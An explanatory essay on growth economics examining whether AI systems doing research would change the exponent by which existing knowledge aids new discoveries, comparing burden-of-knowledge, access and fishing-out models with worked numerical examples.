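# Whether Automated Researchers Would Change How Much Past Knowledge Helps Future Research

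## How models of research count the help that past knowledge gives

Most modern models of economic growth attribute the long-run rise in income per person to new ideas. They describe how ideas are produced with an equation called the idea production function, which gives the number of new ideas an economy finds in a year from its number of researchers and the stock of knowledge they start with. One exponent in the equation represents the effect of existing knowledge on new research, and economists have had only human researchers to estimate it from. An automated researcher, meaning an AI system that does a researcher's work with little or no human help, might read and use far more of a literature than any person can. Whether that would change the exponent is an open question.

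In these models, an idea is a recipe or a set of instructions. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of a computer chip design. Once someone has invented it, ten factories can use it as easily as one, whereas a machine or an engineer can only be in one factory at a time. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number per person, and much of the theory depends on how that stock grows.

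### The equation

New ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of existing knowledge and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall productivity of research. If δ doubles, the same researchers with the same knowledge find twice as many ideas. The parallel-work exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers add. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the ideas they find. But people who work at the same time tend to duplicate each other's work, so economists usually expect λ to be below 1. At λ = 0.75, doubling the researchers gives about 1.7 times as many ideas.

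The remaining parameter is φ (phi), the knowledge-feedback exponent, which is the subject here. If the stock of knowledge doubles while the number of researchers stays fixed, the effect on research output depends only on φ.

| φ | New ideas per year after A doubles | Yearly growth rate of A after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | the same |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 times as high |
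| 0 | the same number | half as high |
| −1 | half as many | a quarter as high |

The growth rate is new ideas divided by the existing stock, so it falls whenever new ideas increase more slowly than the stock. The row for 0.5 can be confusing because growth slows even though past knowledge helps each researcher find more than before. A 1 per cent improvement now requires more new ideas than it did, so the same number of researchers take longer to achieve it.

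Many economists care mainly about percentage improvements and therefore prefer another exponent, β (beta), the difficulty exponent. It equals 1 − φ and measures how fast proportional progress per unit of research effort falls as knowledge grows. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) says he has gone back and forth between the two exponents in his own papers. Economists who write that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean that β is above 0, which makes φ less than 1 but not necessarily negative.

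If the number of researchers is fixed, φ also determines how knowledge grows over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows this for any equation of this form. Knowledge grows linearly at φ = 0, with the square of time at 0.5, and exponentially at 1. Above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; such a curve could at most fit for a while before some limit takes over.

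### One number for help and hindrance

Existing knowledge both helps and hinders new research, and φ measures the net effect. Earlier discoveries supply methods, instruments and results that later researchers build on. Economists call this effect "standing on shoulders", and it raises φ. But researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, and this "fishing out" effect lowers φ by leaving harder ideas for later. In his 2004 chapter, Jones compares research to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

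φ combines the help that past knowledge gives with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that every doubling of knowledge makes researchers 1.5 times as effective, through better tools and methods, but also halves the chance that a given line of enquiry leads anywhere new. Output per researcher then falls to 0.75 of what it was, which corresponds to a φ of about −0.4. If researchers made better use of past knowledge, so that each doubling made them twice as effective but still halved that chance, the two effects would cancel and φ would rise to 0, even though the remaining ideas were no easier to find.

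An economist who estimates φ from research effort and results gets only the 0.75, which combines the help and the hindrance from past knowledge. The hindrance may itself have more than one source. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, separate fishing out, which concerns the ideas that remain, from the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that a researcher must learn before reaching the frontier. Only the burden of knowledge depends on who is doing the learning.

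### What the exponent does to long-run growth

Divide the equation by A and the growth rate of knowledge comes out as δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ). For that rate to hold steady, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. If knowledge grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Set the two equal and

g = λn / (1 − φ)

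If λ = 1, the research workforce grows by 3 per cent a year, and φ = −2, knowledge grows by 1 per cent a year. If φ rose to −1, the same workforce growth would raise knowledge by 1.5 per cent a year. Over a century, the stock of knowledge would grow 2.7-fold at the first rate and 4.4-fold at the second, so a change in φ makes a substantial difference even when φ stays well below zero.

The formula is undefined at φ = 1, because its denominator is zero. Paul Romer assumed φ = 1 in his 1990 model, which brought ideas to the centre of growth theory. In this case the growth rate no longer depends on the stock of knowledge and equals δ × L^λ. A constant number of researchers is then enough to sustain exponential growth for ever, and if λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

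Industrial countries have increased their research workforces enormously without any such acceleration. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) made this objection and proposed a modified Romer model in which φ is below 1 and long-run growth depends on population growth instead. In this model, extra researchers speed growth up for a time, but the growth rate gradually falls back as the stock of knowledge grows, and only continued growth in the number of researchers can sustain it. Researchers cannot outnumber the population, so in the very long run n, the growth rate of the number of researchers, can be no higher than population growth. Later measurements have mostly favoured Jones over Romer. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early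 1970s.

The formula changes when research also needs equipment. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) adds a term for capital, which itself grows as ideas make the economy richer. If φ, the exponent on knowledge, is 0.5 and the exponent on research labour is 0.4, long-run growth is 0.8 times n without capital in research, and 1.25 times n if capital has an exponent of 0.1. In the second case, knowledge also helps research by increasing capital, while φ stays the same. An acceleration in research is therefore not in itself evidence that φ has changed.

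### Why estimates from different studies do not compare

Jones's 2021 paper gives β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole, so φ is about −2. For chip density it gives β of about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. Part of the gap may well be real, but φ can only be interpreted relative to how A is measured, and the two estimates measure A differently. They are therefore not enough to conclude that past knowledge helps chip engineers and hinders nearly everyone else.

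Agrawal and his co-authors cite an estimate that the stock of scientific papers grows by 8 to 9 per cent a year. Productivity in the United States, the usual measure of A for a whole economy, grows by roughly 1 per cent. With 3 per cent growth in researchers and λ = 1, the steady growth formula gives a φ of about 0.6 if A is measured by papers, growing at 8 per cent, and −2 if it is measured by productivity, even though the researchers and the years are the same. The choice of measure matters even within one technology. Counting the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of those on its surface doubles β from 0.2 to 0.4, because the count along the edge is the square root of the count on the surface.

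In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) discuss whether to use a series X, its logarithm or its exponential as A. They narrow the choice, but don't settle it, by asking whether exponential growth in research effort should eventually produce exponential growth in the measure. For a chess program, they use the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given strength, which more plausibly meets this test than the program's rating does.

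Economy-wide productivity also can't be observed directly. Economists infer it from the part of output that labour, capital and schooling don't explain, so their estimates depend on their assumptions. Erdil and his co-authors give two calculations for China after 1978. In one, productivity grew by 3.6 per cent a year, and in the other, which uses different figures for real output, it grew by roughly zero. A disagreement that large would make any estimate of φ based on these figures unreliable.

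The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated β for American cotton from 1969 to 2009 using two measures of effort. One gave a β of 2.5 and the other −0.9, which correspond to φ values of −1.5 and 1.9. Across all their cases, β ranged from −0.9 to 7.2. They gave no β for medicine, where they measured results in years of life saved, because it would depend on the units.

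Moreover, only the ratio of λ to β can be inferred from steady growth. In models of AI research, this ratio is called the returns parameter, r. Jones gets a β of 3 by assuming λ = 1. Had he assumed 0.5, the same data would have given β of about 1.5 and φ of about −0.5. So the φ of 0.5 that Besiroglu and colleagues adopt as consistent with their survey of earlier estimates does not straightforwardly contradict Jones's −2. Comparing exponents can be meaningful within a single study that uses one measure and one assumed λ, but mostly not between studies.

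### Gains in level and gains in exponent

The A in the equation stands for everything anyone has discovered, but no researcher knows all of it. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the standard function assumes access to this existing stock and the ability to combine its parts, without modeling either one explicitly.

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. In their account, this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. For example, a company that does its own chemistry is better placed to profit from a university's chemistry. The term has since spread, and here it means the ability of any researcher, human or machine, to find, understand and apply knowledge that others have produced.

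Better absorptive capacity could multiply output by a constant, as a rise in δ does (a level effect), or it could raise φ, which would change how output responds to further additions to knowledge (an exponent effect). The table starts from φ = −1 and an output of 100 ideas a year, with today's stock of knowledge set to 1. The number of researchers is fixed in every row but the last, where it grows by 3 per cent a year and λ = 1.

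| Stock of knowledge | No change (φ = −1) | Level effect (output doubles) | Exponent effect (φ rises to −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 16 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| Long-run growth per year | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2% |

The level effect raises output far more at first. The exponent effect does nothing on the first day, matches the level effect when knowledge has quadrupled, and is four times as large by the last line of output. How long this takes depends on the field. At 1.5 per cent a year, knowledge takes more than 90 years to quadruple, whereas chip density took four years when it doubled every two. An observer who measured output soon after the change would see a large gain from the level effect and none from the exponent effect, and would learn little about which mattered more in the end.

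A level effect leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, but the economy grows faster than it otherwise would while it moves to the higher level, sometimes for generations. Jones attributes more than 80 per cent of American growth since 1950 to changes of this sort, including longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. He also calculates how long an economy that starts at 2 per cent growth takes to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1 per cent. It takes 14 years if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2, as in the chip industry. When β is small, a level effect could be mistaken for a permanent change in growth for longer than a human lifetime.

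Ord describes recent work in which L stands for AI labour, the product of computing power and software efficiency, while β plays the same role as it did when L stood for human labour. But the estimates of β, and therefore of φ, are based on human researchers, who spend years learning a field and read only a small part of what it has published. It is unclear whether these estimates would hold for a machine that had read all of it.

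## The view that the exponent depends on how much researchers can absorb

Some economists attribute much of what keeps φ low to limits on how much human researchers can learn. Knowledge keeps growing while a person's capacity to learn hardly changes, so each generation works with a smaller share of what earlier generations found out. On this view, φ would be higher for researchers without that limit. Two models make this claim precise enough to check, one dealing with what researchers choose to learn and the other with how much existing knowledge they can reach.

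### Choosing what to learn

Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, started from the observations that people are born knowing nothing and that the frontier of knowledge moves. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who modified Romer's growth model.) People can inherit a factory, but even the child of two physicists has to learn physics from the beginning. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones adds that "one must first climb up their backs", and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows.

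Jones (2008), in a revision under the same title, turned this into a model of careers. At the start of adult life, each person either takes a wage job or becomes an innovator. An innovator picks an area of application, such as airplanes or drugs. Each area draws on foundational knowledge, which for airplanes includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Jones pictures this knowledge as a circle with the same depth, D, all the way round. The innovator chooses her breadth, b, which is the fraction of the circle she masters, so she has to learn an amount b × D.

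The researcher pays the full cost of learning, (b × D)^c, before she starts work. Her income from ideas rises with b^v, where b is the breadth of her knowledge, because new ideas come from combining facts, theories and methods, and someone who knows more of them has more to combine. The exponent v has to be smaller than c, or she would always want to learn more. She also avoids crowded specialities, where people duplicate each other's work.

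When a researcher widens her expertise by 1 per cent, the cost of her training rises by c per cent and her lifetime income from ideas rises by v per cent. She stops where the extra cost equals the extra income, which happens when training costs a fraction v/c of that lifetime income. For illustration, if v were 0.5 and c were 2, training would cost a quarter of it. The fraction is the same in every generation and field, however deep the knowledge has become, and most of Jones's other results follow from this one.

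Suppose the economy's productivity doubles between one generation and the next. Incomes then double, and so does spending on training. With c = 2, doubling the spending produces only 1.41 times as much learning. If the depth of knowledge has grown 2.83-fold, younger researchers learn half as large a fraction of their field as older ones did. In general, if depth grows as A^d, where A is the economy's productivity, researchers become narrower whenever d is larger than 1/c. In the example, d is 1.5 and 1/c is 0.5.

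Researchers with narrower expertise need larger teams. In the 2008 model, an idea requires expertise from the whole circle, so researchers with breadth b work in teams of 1/b members, rounded up. If breadth falls from a quarter of the circle to an eighth, the team grows from four to eight. Jones illustrates this with the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

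In the model, people move towards fields that pay better for the effort of learning, and the crowding evens out incomes. Since training costs a fixed fraction of income, researchers in deep and shallow fields spend the same amount on it. Researchers in deep fields therefore specialize more narrowly and work in bigger teams than those in shallow fields, but they don't train for longer. Jones found this pattern among inventors in American patent records.

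### A lower exponent without harder ideas

In the model, one innovator's output is proportional to A^h × b^v, leaving aside the duplication that λ already covers. The exponent h is the effect of existing knowledge on a researcher whose breadth stays fixed. It is positive where standing on shoulders outweighs fishing out, and negative where fishing out is stronger. But breadth doesn't stay fixed. It changes in proportion to A^(1/c − d), and when this replaces b in the formula for output, the overall exponent on knowledge becomes

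φ = h − v(d − 1/c)

Jones's formula for steady growth is then the familiar λn / (1 − φ), with this expression in place of φ:

g = λn / (1 − h + v(d − 1/c))

If h is 0, the ideas themselves get neither harder nor easier to find, and φ is −0.5 with the same invented numbers as before. Each doubling of productivity halves a researcher's breadth and cuts her output to 0.71 of what it was. An economist who saw only that fall might wrongly conclude that good ideas were running out. If λ is 0.75 and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, steady growth is 0.5 per cent a year, compared with 0.75 per cent if breadth stayed constant.

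Benjamin Jones accepts that productivity figures can't distinguish a growing burden of knowledge from fishing out, because narrower expertise and exhausted ideas would both make innovations smaller or rarer. He relies instead on the behaviour of individual inventors, because fishing out gives them no particular reason to specialise or work in larger teams. Fishing out could still be happening at the same time, so the 2008 version allows two readings. The burden might be the real cause of effects that look like fishing out, or it might reduce productivity further while fishing out is also happening. The absorption view requires only the second reading, but its more ambitious forms require something close to the first.

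The 2005 paper also includes a version that counts years of training. Suppose that breadth holds steady, that each doubling of productivity adds about seven years of training, and that the death rate and population growth add up to 3 per cent a year. Seven more years of training then reduce the share of living researchers who have finished it by about a fifth. If the count of researchers includes trainees, this lowers φ by 0.3, though ideas are again no harder to find.

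Jones saw three things that could counter the drag. Past knowledge could become more useful to each researcher, which would raise h. A scientific revolution could simplify a field so that newcomers had less to learn. Schools could also teach more efficiently, though he expected physiology to limit this. In the formula, a simplification that reduced d from 1.5 to 0.5 would remove the drag and bring φ back to 0. An AI system that condensed a literature for human readers would also lower d if its summaries left out nothing the readers needed.

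### Access as an exponent

Agrawal and colleagues start from the stock of knowledge and leave out careers. If the world holds A units of knowledge, one researcher can draw on A^a of them, where a, the access exponent, lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0.5, a researcher can draw on 10 units when the stock is 100 and 100 units when it is 10,000, so her share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. This falling share represents the burden of knowledge in their model. The A^a units include what she can look up as well as what she remembers, so libraries and search engines affect a.

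New ideas come from combining old ones. A researcher with 10 units of knowledge can include or leave out each one, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. With 100 units, she has about 10^30. In general, a researcher who can use A^a units of the existing knowledge A has 2^(A^a) possible combinations. Most are worthless, and some of the useful ones are already part of A, so the problem is finding the few that are both useful and new.

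The parameter θ (theta), between 0 and 1, governs how well researchers turn possible combinations into discoveries. If Z is the number of combinations and k is a constant, then

New ideas per researcher = k × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

At θ = 1, discoveries rise in proportion to the number of combinations. At θ = 0, the formula gives zero divided by zero, but it still has a definite limit. Z^θ is the same as e^(θ ln Z), and when θ is very small this is close to 1 + θ ln Z. Subtracting 1 and dividing by θ leaves ln Z. Since Z is 2^(A^a), its logarithm is A^a × ln 2. With L^λ for the number of researchers after allowing for duplication, the whole economy produces

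New ideas per year = k × ln 2 × L^λ × A^a

This is the standard idea production function, with φ equal to a. The table shows how the formula approaches it when a = 0.5 and k = 1.

| θ | New ideas per researcher, A = 100 | New ideas per researcher, A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | about 10^30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,230 |
| 0.01 | 7.2 | 100 |
| 0 | 6.9 | 69 |

In the last row, a hundredfold increase in knowledge raises output tenfold, as an exponent of 0.5 implies. In the rows above it, output rises faster, and at the higher values of θ it rises implausibly fast.

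Agrawal and colleagues describe what searching at θ = 0 might look like. A researcher starts from a combination that already works and changes one element at a time. With 10 units of knowledge she has 10 changes to try, and with 100 she has 100. The number of attempts grows in proportion to her knowledge, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. A positive θ means she can search more of the combinations. Agrawal and colleagues expect deep learning to help with this, particularly where the elements interact in complicated ways.

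### What better access does to growth

Because φ equals a in the limit, steady growth is λn / (1 − a). The table uses λ = 0.75 and a research workforce that grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Access exponent a | Units one researcher can use, A = 10,000 | Units one researcher can use, A = 1,000,000 | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 251 | 3,981 | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 251,189 | 7.5% |
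| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | no steady rate |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AI tools for finding knowledge should raise a, and with it the long-run growth rate. Their examples include Google, Meta (a search service for scientific papers, not the owner of Facebook) and BenchSci, which extracts reports on antibodies and other compounds from millions of papers to help scientists choose the right ones for an experiment.

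Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 adds less than half a percentage point to growth, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 adds more than five and a half. At a = 0.9, a researcher can use about 40 per cent of a stock of 10,000 units, but only 25 per cent of a stock of a million. The share stops shrinking only at a = 1, which is Romer's case. In that case, if the number of researchers keeps growing by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate itself doubles about every 92 years.

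A rise in a also has an immediate effect, because A, the number of units of knowledge, is already well above 1. With a stock of 10,000 units, going from 0.5 to 0.6 gives every researcher 2.5 times as much usable knowledge. Growth jumps from 1.5 per cent to about 3.8 per cent, then declines slowly towards 1.9 per cent, and is still at 2.5 per cent after 92 years. In the first decade an observer would mostly see the jump, which a level effect could produce equally well.

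Agrawal and colleagues argue that search tools should raise a, but they do not derive this link. To raise a, a tool has to help more as the literature grows. A tool that let every researcher draw on twice as much knowledge, whatever the size of the literature, would change A^a into 2 × A^a and leave steady growth at 1.5 per cent. Search engines plausibly meet this condition, since looking something up among ten million papers takes little longer than among a hundred thousand. But a researcher still has to read and understand what the search engine finds, and the time this takes doesn't shrink as the literature grows.

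### Why the power to search fades

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls towards zero as knowledge grows, because each new idea adds to the number of possible combinations until there are too many for any method to search. A new AI tool can raise θ for a time. Their examples are Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might make good drugs, and Deep Genomics, which predicts what changes to DNA will do inside a cell. Such tools speed up discovery on the way to the steady state but do not change the steady growth rate. The same is true of anything that raises the constant k. Of the improvements in the basic model, only better access permanently affects growth.

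They acknowledge a second reason for the assumption. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit, which no reasonable growth model could accommodate. Suppose θ stays at 0.01 and a is 0.5, with a fixed number of researchers. The growth rate falls at first, much as it would at θ = 0. But 2^(A^a) raised to any positive power eventually grows faster than A, so the growth rate starts to rise once the stock of knowledge passes about 53,000 units. At θ = 0.001, the turning point comes at about 5.3 million units. A smaller θ only delays the explosion, and the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date, like those Ord describes for φ above 1.

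The long-run value of φ therefore depends on an untested assumption about search. In the model, φ equals *a* only because θ falls to zero. If automated researchers were so good at searching combinations that θ settled above zero, no constant φ would describe their work.

The assumption that θ reaches zero also makes it harder to explain why researchers work in teams. Agrawal and colleagues extend the model to groups whose members know different things, so that a team of m people can draw on m × A^a units of knowledge. At θ = 0.1, two researchers with 10 units each produce 20 ideas in total when they work separately and 30 when they pool what they know. At θ = 0, pooling gains them nothing, because output is proportional to the knowledge each person brings. The growth result depends on this limit, which gives researchers no reason to form larger teams, although they have been doing so for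 decades. Either θ is still well above zero, or teams exist for the reason Benjamin Jones gives, that some ideas need several kinds of expertise to carry out.

### A model that cannot produce a negative exponent

At θ = 0, the difficulty exponent β is 1 − a. β would be zero for a researcher with full access, so in the model, limited access accounts for the whole decline in research productivity. The formula also means that φ can't be negative, because a lies between 0 and 1.

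Charles Jones puts φ at about −2 for the American economy. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, report −2.1 from the work of Bloom and colleagues. For φ to be −2, a would also have to be −2. Each time the world's stock of knowledge doubled, the knowledge a researcher could draw on would then fall to a quarter of what it was, which is far worse than failing to keep up with the stock's growth.

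No value of θ makes φ negative. Any positive θ gives more discoveries than θ = 0. Even a negative θ, which Agrawal and colleagues do not consider, would only make output per researcher level off as knowledge grew, so φ would approach 0 from above. In this model extra knowledge can only add combinations, so it never reduces the number of ideas a researcher finds. Agrawal and colleagues do say that many of the useful combinations are already known and treat this as fishing out, but nothing in the formula depletes the supply of good ideas.

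Full access to past knowledge raises growth much less in a modified version of the model that multiplies output by A^(−f), where f measures how quickly good ideas are used up. In this version, φ equals a − f. With a = 0.5 and f = 2.5, φ is −2, as in Charles Jones's estimate, and full access raises it to −1.5. Under the earlier table's assumptions, steady growth then rises from 0.25 to 0.3 per cent a year. In the original model, the same improvement in access moves the economy from steady growth of 1.5 per cent a year to Romer's case, where growth no longer settles at a steady rate.

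Measuring A by the number of scientific papers offers a partial defence, since a φ of about 0.6 then fits and papers are arguably closer to units of knowledge that a researcher might or might not know. But Agrawal and colleagues place their function inside Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, where income per person grows exactly as fast as A, so if A grows by 8 per cent a year, income should too. They could avoid this by letting productivity rise more slowly than knowledge, for instance as A^(1/8), so that 8 per cent growth in papers would produce about 1 per cent growth in productivity. The growth rates in the table would shrink by the same factor, and a rise in a from 0.5 to 0.6 would add about 0.05 percentage points a year.

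Some estimates are positive. Almeida and colleagues also cite Ang and Madsen, who put φ at 0.98 using data from 26 countries between 1870 and 2010, and Klüppel and Knott, whose estimates run from 1.02 to 1.24. Agrawal's model allows a φ of 0.98, but that value would mean human researchers already have almost complete access and an automated researcher would have very little to gain. An estimate above 1 falls outside the range of a. Different measures may explain part of the spread, but in this model only estimates well inside the range from 0 to 1 leave much room for better access.

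### An exponent that depends on the stock of AI

In one of their own models, Almeida and colleagues let φ vary with the amount of AI in the economy. They divide knowledge into AI technology and general technology, each with its own human researchers. In general research,

φ = ln(constant + AI stock / general stock)

They reason that AI helps people combine, summarise and organise existing knowledge, so past discoveries become more useful as AI grows relative to everything else. Unlike in the access model, φ can be negative, and it depends on a ratio, so it would fall again if general knowledge outgrew AI.

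If the constant is zero, as it is when they analyse how the model behaves over time, φ starts at about −3.7, because their starting figures put the AI stock at about a fortieth of the general stock. φ would reach 0 when the two stocks were equal and 1 when the AI stock was about 2.7 times the general stock. As the AI stock grew relative to the general stock, the same economy could move from strong fishing out to ordinary standing on shoulders and perhaps to Romer's case.

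Whether it gets that far depends on AI research. In a steady state the two stocks grow at the same rate. If both fields have the same λ and the same growth in researchers, φ in general research must then equal φ in AI research. Almeida and colleagues set the difficulty exponent of AI research at 0.14, so φ in both fields would settle at 0.86. They also set λ at 0.1, a very low value that implies heavy duplication. With 1 per cent growth in researchers, these numbers give steady growth of about 0.7 per cent a year. This is hard to reconcile with their simulation, in which long-run growth starts near 15 per cent and falls to nearly −3 per cent as projected American population growth turns negative.

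Their wider conclusion, that a growth explosion would need very specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values, depends less on that simulation. In their model, growth in both kinds of technology spikes briefly and then falls back. In the long run it follows population, because human researchers produce the AI stock as well as everything else. This result applies to AI as a tool for people. An automated researcher would itself add to the number of researchers, and their equation doesn't account for that.

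They chose the logarithm without estimating it from data. With a different function, φ might rise sooner or level off well below 1. The model mainly shows that φ can depend on the state of technology without causing a permanent explosion, but it provides no evidence that φ does depend on it.

### From human researchers to machines

Benjamin Jones describes a person as a vessel that absorbs information at a limited rate and has limited capacity and limited time on earth. An AI system that read every paper in a field and could use all of them would largely escape these limits. If the burden of learning is part of what lowers the exponent φ for people, φ should be higher for such a system. Forecasts of AI research that rely on estimates from human researchers would then understate how much AI research gains from past knowledge.

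Each human researcher has to be educated separately, whereas a developer can train an AI system once and copy it. In Jones's terms, what the system has learned can be transferred as easily as ownership of a factory.

But making learning easier doesn't by itself raise φ. In the example with invented numbers that gave φ = −0.5, suppose that learning a given amount takes one-hundredth of the effort. A researcher can then learn 10 times as much, because the effort rises with the square of the amount. If she covered 1 per cent of her field before, she now covers 10 per cent, and her output rises about 3.2-fold. The depth of the field still grows faster than her learning, so her breadth still halves with each doubling of productivity. Easier learning therefore has only a level effect, and φ remains −0.5.

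The result changes once the researcher can cover the whole field. Suppose that learning takes 10,000 times less effort for someone who covered 10 per cent of her field. She could now learn ten times as much as the field contains. In the 2005 version of the model, breadth cannot exceed 100 per cent, so hers stays there until productivity has grown tenfold. During that time φ equals h, which is 0 in the example. Jones noticed that breadth could reach this limit but set the case aside as less interesting, though it may be the most important case for an automated researcher.

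The two models differ on how far φ would then rise. In the limiting case of Agrawal and colleagues, complete access raises φ to 1, whatever its value for human researchers, because limited access was the only thing lowering it. In Benjamin Jones's model, φ rises only to h. If φ is −2 for human researchers and the burden of knowledge lowers it by 0.5, a machine that knew its whole field would still have a φ of −1.5. If the burden accounts for the full −2, the machine's φ would be 0. The result from Agrawal and colleagues is therefore an upper bound for this argument so long as θ goes to zero. To find the actual rise under Jones's model, someone would have to measure how much the burden lowers φ.

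The economists who built these models have since taken a more cautious approach to AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat it as a tool that helps scientists search large numbers of combinations rather than a full replacement for them. They find that its returns differ between stages of research. AI helps strongly with design, as AlphaFold does with protein structure, and more subtly with choosing questions. It also helps more in biology, which is rich in data, than in physics, which has few anomalies to learn from. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, links changes in AI capabilities to research results and proposes measurements that would connect AI benchmarks to opportunities in particular fields. If the gains vary this much, a machine might reach the ceiling on breadth in one field long before another, and φ would rise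 at different times in different fields.

In both versions of his burden model, h is the effect of past knowledge on a researcher whose breadth doesn't change. Economists have had no direct way to observe h for someone who knows a whole field. If h is well below zero, each new idea will be harder to reach than the last, even for a machine that has read everything.

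## The view that ideas themselves get harder to find

Some economists think research slows mainly because the remaining ideas are harder to find, which would slow any researcher, however well read. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) formalizes this view. In his model, researchers search at random among possible production techniques, and industry uses the best one found so far. Progress slows because each improvement makes the best technique harder to beat, regardless of how much the researchers know.

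### Drawing from a fixed pool

Each attempt at an invention is one draw from the pool. Techniques vary in quality, and the chance that a draw has quality above x is x^(−κ), which is a power law, or Pareto distribution. The larger the exponent κ (kappa), the rarer excellent techniques are. One draw in ten has quality above 10 when κ = 1, but only one in 1,000 does when κ = 3.

The next step is to work out how good the best draw will be after N attempts. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares the problem to weather records. If a town has kept N days of temperatures and its climate is stable, the chance that today sets a new record is about 1/N. The same is true of draws from any continuous distribution. If A is the quality of the best technique so far, the chance that the next draw beats it is therefore about 1/N. But that chance is also A^(−κ). Setting the two equal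 gives

A = N^(1/κ)

Luck will move the actual record above or below this value. If each of L researchers makes one draw a year, N rises by L a year. Raising A by one unit takes about κ × A^(κ−1) draws, so

New progress per year = (1/κ) × L × A^(1−κ)

This is the standard idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − κ, so the difficulty exponent β equals κ. Researchers affect only the number of draws, and the exponent on knowledge comes entirely from the tail of the distribution.

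The table works through the case of κ = 3, where φ is −2, as in Jones's estimate for the American economy.

| Draws so far (N) | Best technique (A) | Chance that the next draw beats it | Average gain when it does | Further draws needed to double A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 7,000 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 50% | 56,000 |
| 64,000 | 40 | 1 in 64,000 | 50% | 448,000 |

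Successes become rarer, but each one still improves on the old technique by the same percentage on average.

Suppose the research workforce grows by 3 per cent a year, so that A grows by 1 per cent. If machines then took over and drew twice as fast as people, N would eventually be double what it would otherwise have been, and A would be 1.26 times as high. Machines that drew 1,000 times as fast would triple A within a year and eventually raise it tenfold. In both cases growth would settle back to 1 per cent, because faster drawing raises δ but does not change κ. The gain is therefore a level effect, though a very large one. Raising φ from −2 to −1.5 with no change in speed would lift growth to 1.2 per cent, but would take more than a thousand years to match that tenfold gain.

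Kortum built the model to explain why, over about forty years, the number of patents had stayed roughly constant and productivity had kept growing at much the same rate even though research employment had risen sharply. In the model, an invention earns a patent if it beats the best existing technique for making the same product. If this year's draws make up 3 per cent of the N draws so far, and each has a 1/N chance of success, the expected number of successes per product is 0.03, however many researchers there are. The number of patents therefore stays flat as the workforce grows.

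An earlier version, Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), used the same trends to work out the shape of the pool. If growth is steady while the number of patents stays flat, the average patent must bring the same percentage improvement in every decade, and only a power law has this property. The power law is thus inferred from aggregate figures, since undiscovered techniques cannot be surveyed.

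The value of κ also depends on how much productivity growth comes from research. When Kortum set κ to match statistical estimates of how productivity responds to past research, industrial research accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of observed productivity growth. That implies a κ five to ten times as large as it would be if research accounted for all of the growth, and a φ much further below zero.

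### When knowledge shows where to draw

In Kortum's model, past research affects researchers only by raising the standard that a new technique has to beat. Kortum left out any help from earlier discoveries to keep the model simple, not because he thought such help unimportant. He suggested that general knowledge might shift the distribution of undiscovered techniques, but left this for later work.

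Knowledge might help researchers avoid hopeless attempts. If one informed attempt is worth A^s random draws, φ becomes 1 − κ + s. With κ = 3 and s = 0.5, φ rises from −2 to −1.5. Knowledge might also improve the techniques still to be found. If every doubling of A doubled the quality of all of them, they would improve as fast as the best known technique. The chance of beating it would then never fall, and φ would be 1, as in Romer's model.

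An AI system that had read a whole literature could plausibly choose what to try better than any person. But as with the search tools that Agrawal and colleagues describe, this would raise φ only if its advantage over people kept growing as the stock of knowledge grew.

Kortum cites Ricardo Caballero and Adam Jaffe, who used patent citations to estimate how much each generation of patents helped later inventors and found that the help had declined. That suggests a weak or shrinking s. But the inventors were human and may have overlooked much useful past work, so the finding is also consistent with limited absorption.

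### Research productivity in the United States

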